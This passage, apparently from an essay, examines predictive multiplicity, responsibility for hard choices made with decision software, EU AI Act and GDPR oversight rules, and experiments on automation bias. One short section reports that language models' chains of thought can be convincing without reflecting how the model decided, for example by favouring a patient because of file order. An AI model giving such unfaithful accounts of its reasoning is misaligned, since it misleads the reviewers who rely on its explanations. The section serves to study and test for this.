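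### What a reviewer's reasons can do

Suppose a loan officer reviews K's rejection of applicant 5, whose file shows a steady income and a short credit history. She can defend the rejection by pointing to the credit history. If the lender had installed L instead, the software would have recommended a loan, and she could have defended that by pointing to the income. Both reasons are genuine, but the verdict she defends depends on which model the lender bought.

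An explanation of the software's output doesn't remove this difficulty. It may correctly show her that K gave the credit history a lot of weight, but not why the lender uses K instead of a model that gives it less. Marx and colleagues describe a person in the COMPAS data whom a baseline model predicted would reoffend and two other models predicted would not. One of those two had the same error rate as the baseline, and the other's was about one percentage point higher. The less accurate model deducted 7.5 points for a misdemeanour charge, while the baseline deducted 0.2, so accurate explanations of these two models would differ on how much the charge mattered. Marx and colleagues think that reporting such conflicts would guard against "unwarranted rationalization" of whichever model the designers chose.

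Models may make the same prediction about a person but have different explanations for it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses the term "procedural multiplicity" for equally accurate models that reach their predictions in different ways. The 78 Catalan models, for instance, mostly made the same predictions about prisoners, though their weights for the same facts varied a lot.

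Unlike the doctor with two patients, the loan officer can look for evidence that neither model used, such as recent bank statements, because there may be a correct answer about whether applicant 5 will repay. She would first need to know that the case was worth the effort. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes a "conflict ratio", which measures how much the acceptable models disagree about one person. With this ratio, organisations that use high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act could identify people for whom no reliable prediction is possible. With K, L and M, the lender would send the officer applicants 3 to 8.

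### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

Applicant 5 seems to have grounds for complaint, because she would have repaid and K rejected her although an equally accurate model would have approved her. But the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the person it affects unless it also violates some other right.

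Their argument depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means unpredictable, the complaint fails because applicants have no general right to a predictable lender. If it means unconstrained by rules, it hardly applies to an algorithm. The most plausible meaning is that the lender's method serves its aims badly, but it is hard to see why a lender would owe it to applicants to pursue its profits efficiently. A lender wrongs an applicant if it rejects her because of her race, and may wrong her if it breaks a promise about its criteria, but the wrong is then discrimination or the broken promise, not arbitrariness. Multiplicity makes the complaint weaker still, because K serves the lender exactly as well as L does.

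Creel and Hellman think this changes when many organisations use the same model. If ten lenders use K, all ten will reject applicant 5. Being shut out of most loans or jobs seriously damages a person's life, so it needs a justification. An accidental pattern in the training data can't justify exclusion on this scale, and in their view even a well-founded criterion might not. So they recommend making decisions less uniform instead of trying to eliminate arbitrariness, for example by choosing at random among equally good models for each decision. Some of the ten lenders would then approve applicant 5.

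Buying from different suppliers may not be enough because, as Creel and Hellman point out, rival companies often train on the same few datasets. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and warned that employers could systematically screen out the same applicants. Agreement between models harms anyone they are all wrong about, even though it looks reassuring in the Catalan study.

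The first part of the argument works better for a bank than for a prison service. A public authority exercises power on behalf of others, so it can't treat the quality of its decisions as a purely private matter. A prisoner whom RisCanvi rates as high risk also can't apply to another prison system, so a single arbitrary model may exclude him everywhere.

### Choosing a fairer model

Multiplicity also lets designers choose, from several equally accurate models, one that treats groups of people more equally. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than its first one, with some effort and no real loss of accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) also says that multiplicity means accuracy and fairness don't always conflict. If so, a company can't defend a disparity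 as necessary for accuracy unless it has looked for alternatives.

Singh and Castillo provide some evidence for this, although the benefit was much smaller on new cases. They compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom a model labelled as reoffenders. On the training data, the largest gap between groups was 30.1 percentage points for their ordinary scoring models. It fell to 14.2 when they searched for fairer models and gave each prisoner the lowest score from any of them. On the new cases, people released in 2019, the same change reduced the gap from 2.5 points to 0.5.

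A fairness criterion may not single out one model either. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie between models for the COMPAS data by minimising the difference in accuracy between African-Americans and everyone else. They still found 102 models within 1% of the best on this second criterion. They support using such a criterion if the designers care about it, but not merely to eliminate the multiplicity.

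Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule resolves the remaining disagreements in the prisoner's favour, following the legal principle that a defendant should get the benefit of the doubt. Compared with the ordinary models, it cut false positives in 2019 from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the share of missed reoffenders from 17.0% to 31.1%. The model now in use missed 84.3%. Under this rule, the prison service could at least tell a prisoner why it used one model's score and not another's. The prison service can use the rule because one prisoner's low score doesn't raise anyone else's. A hospital with one organ can't, because giving patient A the benefit of the doubt takes the organ away from patient B.

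## Who is answerable when the explanation does not single out the outcome

If the organ goes to patient A, patient B's family may ask the hospital why. They may want to blame someone, to get an explanation, or just to know whose decision it was. Philosophers connect these to different kinds of responsibility, and a doctor can have one kind without the others.

### Herbert decides alone

Kozlovski separates them with a hiring case. Herbert is an executive with the final say over whom his company hires. He interviews and ranks the applicants, offers a job to Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel concludes that Herbert was responsible for discrimination.

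The panel could mean that Herbert is accountable, so that it is fitting to blame him. This requires that he knew what he was doing and had control over it. The panel could also mean that he is answerable, because he is the person who can explain and justify the decision. Or it could mean that the decision is attributable to him, because it reflects what he values. In that case the panel is judging his character as well as his conduct.

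This terminology follows the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, but usage varies. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) notes that some writers on responsibility gaps are concerned with who deserves punishment, while Kiener understands answerability as an obligation to explain and justify conduct. Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024) treats answerability as an ability instead. A hospital can contractually require a doctor to explain and justify her conduct without making her able to do so.

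When Herbert decides alone, he is responsible in all three ways. Even without a computer, different people can be responsible in different ways, as when a manager takes the blame for a decision her employee made.

### Herbert follows the software

Herbert first appeared in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022), four years before Baum's work on AI agents. In that version, the company gives him a decision support system that doesn't show how it reaches its recommendations. The system recommends excluding April because it is biased against Black women. Because the system is accredited, Herbert justifiably believes it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

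Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination. People are responsible for an action under a particular description only if they are in a position to know that they are doing what it describes. If someone turns on a light and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for flicking the switch but not for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her.

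Kozlovski adds that Herbert isn't answerable either. He can explain why he trusted the software but not why it ranked April so low, which makes him little more than a messenger. It would also be unfair to call him racist for a value judgement he never made.

Baum and colleagues argue that the developers, or anyone else, may not be responsible either, because even a well-tested system can go wrong when an applicant has an unusual combination of features, and nobody may have been able to foresee this. The system might even be the least biased that anyone could build. They therefore want a person to make each important decision with the software's advice. Someone who can expect blame has an incentive to be careful. They also compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. It seems unjust if April has nobody to blame either, because people built and used the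 system that harmed her.

### Stating the reasons and their strength

Baum and colleagues argue that for Herbert to be responsible, the software should give its reasons, as a human adviser would. They use "reasons" to mean the information that helped determine the software's output, without implying that it is aware of anything. The explanation should list what counted for and against the applicant, how strongly, and which facts changed the weight of others.

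For instance, April may have studied at Yale only because her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe as cancelling Yale as a reason to hire her, and also as a reason against hiring her. Herbert, who has few scruples, thinks the bribe shows she comes from a rich and well-connected family, and counts it in her favour. If the software reported only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell whether the bribe cancelled a reason for hiring her, was a reason against hiring her, or both.

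An explanation could also expose the original bias. If it listed April's university, hobbies and postcode as decisive, Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the software rates similar applicants.

Their main argument concerns a case in which Herbert and the software disagree. Herbert reviews the top ten applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the software does not. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The software may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case Herbert is wrong. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whether or not he follows the software. He also can't know whether he is wronging April by rejecting her or harming his company by keeping her in his top three.

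If he only follows the software when it agrees with him, the company gains nothing from it. Baum and colleagues think he needs to compare its reasons with his own and find out which is mistaken. One of them may have a fact wrong or give a fact too much weight.

But perhaps nobody made a mistake. In the earlier hiring example, the employer could defend giving experience any weight from 0.5 to 0.6, and changing the weight within that range could reverse the result. If Herbert uses 0.5 and the software uses 0.6, an explanation will show him where they differ, but it won't show that either is wrong.

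Stating the strength of each reason can even make this harder to notice. "Experience: 0.6" accurately describes how the software works, but it suggests that the reasons themselves are that precise. Kozlovski objects to such exact weights, as in the mutiny case.

He also objects that a system may use thousands of variables that each contribute very little, so singling out a few would be misleading. Baum and colleagues can reply that people's explanations also select a few reasons out of many, and that software could provide more detail on request. This reply seems reasonable if a few reasons do matter most, but it doesn't answer the objection about exact weights.

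### Why A, and why A rather than B

Kozlovski imagines a meal-planning system that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear, and explains that the banana is creamy. The user asks whether this means that creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness. The system says no, and that creaminess simply makes the banana good. The user then asks whether soft fruit is better than crunchy fruit, and the system again says no. It accepts that the pear's sweetness was a reason to choose the pear, but repeats that it chose the banana because it is creamy, which leaves the user confused.

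The system's answers are about what is good in a banana, but the user wants a contrastive explanation, one that tells us why one thing happened rather than another. For the two patients, we can separate three questions:

1. Why is it acceptable to give the organ to A?
2. What made the software recommend A rather than B?
3. Why does A have a better claim than B?

If the choice is hard, the doctor can answer question 1 by pointing to A's age and general health. Question 2 also has an answer, because something made the software recommend A, even if it was only the order of the files. Question 3 has no answer, because A doesn't have a better claim.

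Kozlovski says that the doctor needs to know specifically why the system selected A, and that a single factor, such as A's age or number of children, wouldn't be enough because other factors favour B. He is right that a single factor only answers question 1. But he could be asking for an answer to question 2 or to question 3, and in a hard choice only question 2 can be answered. Software that presented an answer to question 3 would give the doctor false information.

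People can easily mistake an answer to question 2 for an answer to question 3. The manager who saw scores of 6.4 and 6.2 might do this, and so might a doctor who learns that B would have come first after two more months on the waiting list. That may be a correct account of how the software ranks patients, but it doesn't show that two more months of waiting should outweigh whatever favours A.

### Accountability and hidden reasons

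Kozlovski thinks that explaining why A is acceptable may be enough for accountability, because it seems to matter most that the decision didn't rest on bad reasons. The argument from Herbert's disagreement with the software supports this. Herbert couldn't know whether he was wronging April or harming his company, but a doctor who knows that A and B are both eligible can know that she isn't wronging anyone by choosing A, even though her reasons don't settle the choice.

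So patient B also has less need for someone to blame than April does. He may die because the organ went to A, but if the choice was fair, nobody has wronged him. Like Berta, he has suffered a harm for which nobody is blameworthy, but his resulted from a decision people made, and he can reasonably ask them to explain it.

But the doctor can't rule out bad reasons just by confirming that A is eligible. Suppose Abigail and April are both well qualified, and the software chooses between qualified applicants by race. An explanation that mentioned only Abigail's experience would correctly show why she is an acceptable choice but hide the discrimination. Kozlovski mentions a related case in a footnote. The software recommends rejecting April because of her skin colour, and it later emerges that she had forged her diploma. The forgery was a good reason to reject her, but the recommendation wasn't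 based on it. Accountability therefore requires at least a partial answer to question 2, enough to rule out race and other bad reasons for choosing between the candidates.

Language models can give unreliable answers to this question. A model can write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps that leads to its answer, which looks very much like the explanation Herbert needs. But Barez and colleagues warned in 2025, in a passage Kozlovski quotes, that such text can be coherent and convincing without reflecting how the model reached its decision, and that "this gap is not a rare anomaly".

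The same doubt applies to methods that use a second model to explain the first. LIME, the method behind the explanations in the husky and wolf experiment, fits a simple model that behaves like the complex one for cases similar to the one being explained. Baum and colleagues accept such approximations because people also simplify a much more complicated process when they explain their own actions. An approximation is fine if it keeps whatever made the difference between A and B. But in a close case, that could be a very small factor, which a simplification is likely to leave out.

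Hard choices also make unfaithful reasoning harder to catch. Normally a reviewer might notice that the stated reasons don't support the recommendation. But there is a good case for either patient, so a language model could favour A because A's file came first and then produce a sensible argument from A's age and health. The doctor would find nothing wrong with it. A hospital could test for this by reversing the order of the files. If the recommendation switched to B, with an equally sensible argument, neither argument would have given the real reason.

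A system that simply adds up weighted scores avoids this problem, because anyone can see how it reached the total.

### Giving B's family an answer

Kozlovski thinks answerability is much harder to secure than accountability when the reasons don't settle the choice. One objection is that people often choose between balanced options and remain responsible for what they do. Someone who became a lawyer instead of a clarinettist can say what attracted her to law. If asked why she didn't choose music, she may say it would have been a good life too, but she had to pick one. Most of us would accept that answer, so it seems unfair to expect more of a doctor because she used software.

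This objection works if the demand is for an answer to question 3, because nobody should have to provide a reason that doesn't exist. The doctor can truthfully tell B's family that both patients had strong claims, that neither claim was stronger, and that there was only one organ. This will hardly comfort them, but it justifies giving the organ to A, because it shows that the hospital didn't pass over a patient with a better claim.

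The lawyer, however, can also say what decided the matter for her, such as a wish to argue cases in court. If the doctor signed whatever the software recommended, she can only say that it recommended A, and she would have signed for B just as readily. She can answer for giving the organ to an eligible patient, but she was only a messenger for the choice between A and B, as Herbert was.

She could give B's family a better explanation if she knew how the software chose. Suppose it gives the organ to the eligible patient who has waited longest, and the hospital adopted this rule last year after a public consultation. She could then tell them that both patients were eligible, that A had waited longer, and who decided that waiting time should settle such cases. The hospital doesn't have to prove that its rule was the only reasonable one. Kozlovski likewise says that if designers give the software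 a way to resolve these cases, the doctor needs clear and detailed information about the trade-offs it makes.

The doctor may not be the right person to answer for the rule, since she didn't choose it and can't change it. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) argues that answerability requires a named addressee with authority over whatever is being challenged. The addressee must review the evidence, respond with reasons, and record the outcome, even if it is a refusal. So B's family could ask the doctor whether B was eligible, and ask whoever is in charge of the allocation policy why waiting time was the deciding factor.

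### What an operator can object to

Ideally, the doctor could also challenge the recommendation before the organ goes to A. This is operator contestability, the ability of the person using a system to object to its output. Users often can't check independently whether an output is correct, so Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, want systems to supply "defeaters", information that gives the user grounds to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in this case, perhaps because nobody has tested it on patients with A's rare condition. A rebutting defeater is independent information that the output is wrong, such as a new test showing that A's body would reject the organ.

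In a hard choice, the software may work as its designers intended and A may be a perfectly good recipient. But whether the doctor has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the software's output, also depends on what the screen displays. If it shows A as having the stronger claim, she has grounds to doubt this once she learns that a small and equally defensible change in the weights would put B first. The same information gives her no reason to doubt a screen that lists A and B as eligible and shows that A has waited longer.

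She could also choose B without objecting to A, since B is eligible too. But many organisations might ask reviewers to justify departing from a recommendation but not following it. In a hard choice, the doctor could explain why B is acceptable but not why it is better. If the hospital requires her to show that her option is better before she can depart from the recommendation, the software will decide every hard choice.

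Kozlovski expects something similar to happen even without such a policy. A doctor who sees that several options are reasonable may be perplexed, and so less inclined to contest the recommendation and less likely to feel that the decision is hers. Experiments on reviewers can test this psychological prediction.

She might object to the rule itself, because she thinks waiting time shouldn't decide between these patients or suspects that the software favours men whenever a man is eligible. *Let Me Take Over* (2021) argues that an explanation of an output isn't enough for people to contest it effectively. To show that a decision was correct and permissible, someone has to examine the wider context, including whether the decision was fair and what other people and systems did.

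For this, the hospital must collect objections and look for patterns in them. *Lifecycle answerability* gives the example of TREWS, a system that alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. Clinicians could dismiss its alerts, and each dismissal could be recorded as a disagreement. But *Lifecycle answerability* reports that these disagreements had consequences for the institution only where people measured and reviewed the patterns. Similarly, a hospital can learn very little from one doctor's unexplained preference for B, but a regular preference among doctors for the patient who had waited less would be worth investigating.

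### Whose values decide

Attributability raises a different problem, because a recommendation can be free of errors and still reflect someone else's values. Zeiser describes Susan, a recruiter for a large company. She wants a diverse workforce but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she values a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. These judgements make her decisions her own. When she starts using software to rank applicants, she understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs work experience against education or accounts for diversity.

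According to Zeiser, an attributability gap arises when a tool's built-in values significantly influence a decision and the person deciding hasn't endorsed them. Unless that person has some insight into what the tool treats as valuable, its recommendation doesn't express their judgement, even if the tool happens to share their values.

This gap matters more in hard choices. If one applicant is better on any reasonable set of values, Susan and the software will choose the same person even if their values differ slightly. But if two applicants are eligible, a slight difference in values can decide who gets the job, and the software then supplies the only value judgement that affects the outcome.

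Zeiser suggests three ways to keep decisions attributable to people, one of which is to make the tool's values clear enough for the user to endorse them. But if Susan can defend any weight from 0.5 to 0.6, she can endorse 0.6 as reasonable but has no reason to think it expresses her values better than 0.5.

Another option is to let users adjust the tool to fit their own values. Susan would then have to enter a precise weight for experience, although her values aren't that precise. On Chang's theory, she might commit herself to giving experience a little more importance, and the number would reflect that commitment. Or she might enter 0.6 only because the form won't accept a range. The software would behave the same way in either case, so we can't tell from its settings whether the decision is really hers.

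Zeiser would rather have users state or select their values than have software predict them. He is also wary of tools that learn from what other professionals have done, such as one that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting which treatment other physicians would choose. The user may not be able to tell what those physicians valued. If some of them were picking between equally defensible treatments, they may not have made a value judgement.

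The remaining option is for the software to provide information without recommending anything. It could estimate how long each patient would live with the organ and leave the choice to the doctor. This would make the choice of A over B much more clearly hers. But Zeiser points out that such information isn't neutral either, because designers have to decide what to predict, which data to use and what counts as fair. How careful someone is about the facts also reveals what they value, and the doctor leaves some of that care to others. He concludes that attributability is probably a matter of degree.

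He leaves open how much of it we should want, which he thinks depends on how important individual agency is for the task. A company may well want its hiring decisions to reflect Susan's judgement. Patients waiting for an organ might reasonably prefer that their chances not depend on which doctor is on duty and what she values. In that case the decision should reflect the values of whoever sets the allocation policy, and whether it is attributable to the doctor matters less. Meaningful human control permits this, because the person who meets the tracing condition doesn't have to be the doctor.

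That person needn't be able to explain every output. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, wrote in 2024 that explainability is useful but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for addressing responsibility gaps. The organ case supports both points. A complete explanation could trace the recommendation of A to a weight that nobody deliberately chose, which would still leave nobody to answer for it. An official who adopted the waiting-time rule could answer for that rule without knowing how the software estimates survival.

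Baum and colleagues give explanations a bigger role, but they claim only that explanations are often the most suitable way to make someone responsible, and allow that there may be others. Their argument still applies to the official. If the software has a hidden preference for men, her defense of the waiting-time rule, however good, won't explain why B didn't get the organ.

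## What the law asks of human reviewers, and what reviewers do

Legislators have mostly tried to keep people answerable for automated decisions by requiring a human reviewer who can understand the software's recommendation and reject it. A reviewer can have both abilities even when the reasons don't settle the choice. The doctor may understand why A is an acceptable recipient and still be able to give the organ to B. How much the requirement achieves depends on how reviewers use these abilities, and in several experiments they mostly followed the software's recommendations.

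### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

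- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

The reviewer doesn't have to conclude that the recommended option is best, and the list doesn't imply that a best option exists. The doctor could have all five abilities and still face two patients with equally defensible claims.

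The stated purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This makes sense when the software has made a mistake. In a hard choice, though, replacing A with B doesn't reduce the risk, because one patient goes without an organ either way. The doctor can choose B, but the stated purpose gives her no reason to do so.

Article 14's requirement about interpreting the output may be more useful. The manager who takes scores of 6.4 and 6.2 to mean that A is the better applicant has misread them, and a developer who shows him only the totals arguably hasn't enabled him to interpret them correctly. But the article doesn't mention this sort of misreading, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether the requirement covers it.

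For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer is useful here because a match is either right or wrong, so if the two disagree, one of them has made a mistake. But if two doctors disagree about whether to choose A or B, perhaps neither has made a mistake, and even if both choose A, B's claim may be just as strong.

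These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a company that installs hiring software in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply with Article 14.

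The Omnibus also relaxed a rule about training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support the development of this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. So an organisation could comply without having anyone who understands the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

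### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

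Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to show that its decision was the only justified one. If the hospital told B's family that both patients were eligible and that waiting time decided between them, it would probably have explained the main elements of the decision. It would also have to describe the software's role. The doctor's usual answer, that she reviewed the recommendation and agreed with it, might be misleading, because if she would have signed for B just as readily, the software chose between the two patients.

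The family might not have this right, because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and not all of them. If the organ software is high-risk only because it counts as a medical device, it falls under Annex I instead.

The right also has little practical effect for now. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation about the proposed delay, pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, no organisation has to give these explanations. The final law also postpones the classification rules, so the same reasoning should hold until December 2027.

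### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the right applies when a decision concerns an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects. The law allows such decisions in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

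Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, highlights the court's remark that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

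Under this test, what people do with a score matters as well as what they are allowed to do. Their reasons don't have to settle the result, but a person whose judgement hardly ever affects it may not count.

However, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a doctor checks the software's recommendations. A doctor who follows the software in 98 of 100 cases may never open the files, or she may read every one and find that the recommended patient was eligible in all but two. The hospital could find out by giving her test cases in which the software recommends an ineligible patient, since only a careful doctor would object. But a careful doctor may still let the software settle every choice between eligible patients, and those decisions then depend on it as much as a careless doctor's do. It is also unclear how far the judgment applies to a hospital's own software, because it concerned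 a score that one company sent to another.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to process their data. It said that providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but suggested that explaining to what extent different data would have changed the result might be.

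Such an explanation shows the customer what made the difference. If one fewer unpaid bill would have secured the contract, the customer can check whether the bill was really unpaid, which helps them contest the decision. The explanation doesn't show whether an unpaid bill should matter that much.

### The weapons talks

Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their group of experts is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Draft wording from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

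In 2013, Article 36 raised the problem that nobody can explain exactly where expected civilian harm becomes excessive. The word "judgement" fits this problem because a commander can exercise judgement about a borderline attack even if the reasons don't settle whether it is permissible. But the phrase doesn't specify how much she must know or how many attacks one judgement may cover, and "context-appropriate" leaves states plenty of room to disagree about both.

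### Discretion in administrative law

Long before officials had computers, courts had to deal with choices that the law leaves open. In the classic English case, from 1947, the town council of Wednesbury let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under fifteen. The owners challenged this condition and lost. The court held that it could not replace the council's view with its own, and could strike down such a condition only if no reasonable council would have imposed it.

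This is very close to the weak reading of tracking, which requires only that the result be one of the eligible options. Another council could have admitted the children, and its decision would have been lawful too.

Courts also look at how officials reached a decision. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that when officials have to give reasons, those reasons must justify the outcome, and it isn't enough that the outcome could be justified on other grounds. So a hospital that chose between eligible patients by sex could not justify the decision by pointing out afterwards that the chosen patient's age and health made him an acceptable recipient.

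Officials with discretion must also use it. English courts object when an authority applies a policy so rigidly that it won't listen to anyone with something new to say, and German courts treat a complete failure to exercise discretion as a legal error. An official who signs every recommendation without thinking may therefore act unlawfully, even if a careful official could have reached the same results.

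Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Computers may therefore decide alone only where the law already fixes the result. Of all the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring that reasons determine the outcome. But it only covers decisions that no person takes, so a German official with discretion may still use software that recommends an answer, and whether she then exercises her discretion is partly a psychological question.

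### What reviewers do with recommendations

Automation bias is easiest to measure when there is a correct answer. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

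Reviewers' deference may have more to do with being given advice than with the advice coming from a machine. In a 2023 paper, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. They compared how closely people followed a prediction from an algorithm and an equivalent one from a human expert, and found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm.

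The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with the help of either a fair or a biased AI. According to the Commission's summary, participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

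This is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer to remove bias, an idea that the Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls intuitive. But it doesn't show why the reviewers failed. They may have paid little attention, or they may have examined each recommendation and found it defensible, because a system that favours men among well-qualified applicants can recommend an acceptable person every time. We can't separate these explanations by counting how often reviewers followed the system.

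The fair system reduced gender bias in people's choices, but the participants' own biases still affected the results. So giving reviewers more freedom to override also carries a risk, because when the reasons favour neither applicant, the reviewer's prejudice may decide the outcome instead of the software's. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

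A 2025 American experiment comes closer to a hard choice, because the researchers matched the applicants' qualifications. Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The names and group memberships on the CVs suggested that the applicants were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. When people decided alone, or with a system that had no racial preference, they selected applicants from each group at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

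Each of these choices might have been reasonable on its own, but together they were heavily discriminatory. However, matched qualifications may produce exact ties rather than hard choices. The experiment therefore shows how much a recommendation can matter when reasons don't determine the choice, but not whether it matters more in hard choices than in ties.

### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

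Laws that require explanations partly depend on people knowing why they decided as they did. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested this in a 2005 experiment with two colleagues. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. On three of those trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead.

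Participants noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than about a quarter even counting later claims to have noticed something. On the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, so they could not have been the reason for the original choice. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

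People missed the swap about as often when the two faces were quite different as when they looked alike. Hall and Johansson later found something similar with moral opinions. In their 2012 study, 160 people filled in a survey that secretly reversed two of their answers, for example from agreeing with a principle to disagreeing with it. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

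A doctor who reviews a recommendation differs from these participants because she knows that the software suggested A, so at least at first she doesn't mistake its choice for her own. She also has medical training, and far more is at stake than in a survey. So we can't conclude that doctors would fail to notice if someone switched their patients.

But the experiments do suggest that people can give sincere and sensible reasons for an option they didn't choose for those reasons. This should be especially easy in a hard choice, since there are real reasons for both options. A doctor who has signed for A may honestly tell B's family that A's age was decisive, although she would have cited B's time on the waiting list if the software had recommended B. A hospital that relies on reviewers' written reasons to check whether they exercised judgement could easily get the wrong answer.

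### Testing whether balanced reasons discourage objections

Kozlovski suggests that hard choices perplex reviewers and so discourage them from contesting recommendations. None of the experiments above tests this directly, because none compares hard choices with otherwise similar choices where one option is better or the two are exactly tied. Wilson's results fit Kozlovski's suggestion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people don't mind which of two good applicants they select.

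Counting overrides would not settle the matter, because the number depends on what people would have chosen anyway. Suppose that, without software, half of a group of doctors would choose A and half B. With a recommendation for A, 80% choose A. With a recommendation for B, only 30% do. We can measure the software's influence as

D = P(chooses A | software recommends A) − P(chooses A | software recommends B)

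which here is 50 percentage points. Yet doctors override the software in 20% of cases when it recommends A and in 30% when it recommends B. A hospital manager who saw an average override rate of 25% might believe that the doctors were very independent. In an easy case, where every doctor would have chosen A anyway, an override rate of zero is compatible with the software having no influence at all.

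Researchers could test the suggestion properly by showing transplant doctors three kinds of realistic patient pairs: some in which one patient clearly has the better claim, some in which the patients are as close to identical as possible, and some that present a hard choice. They could identify the hard choices beforehand by using the small improvement test with a separate group of doctors. For each pair, they would randomly assign doctors to see a recommendation for patient A, one for patient B, or none.

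The important comparison is between the ties and the hard choices. In both, neither patient has the better claim, but only the hard choices should be perplexing. Comparing bad recommendations with reasonable ones is less informative, because it would be no surprise if doctors resisted the bad ones more. If Kozlovski is right, D should be larger for the hard choices than for the ties, and the doctors should report more perplexity and less sense that the decision was theirs.

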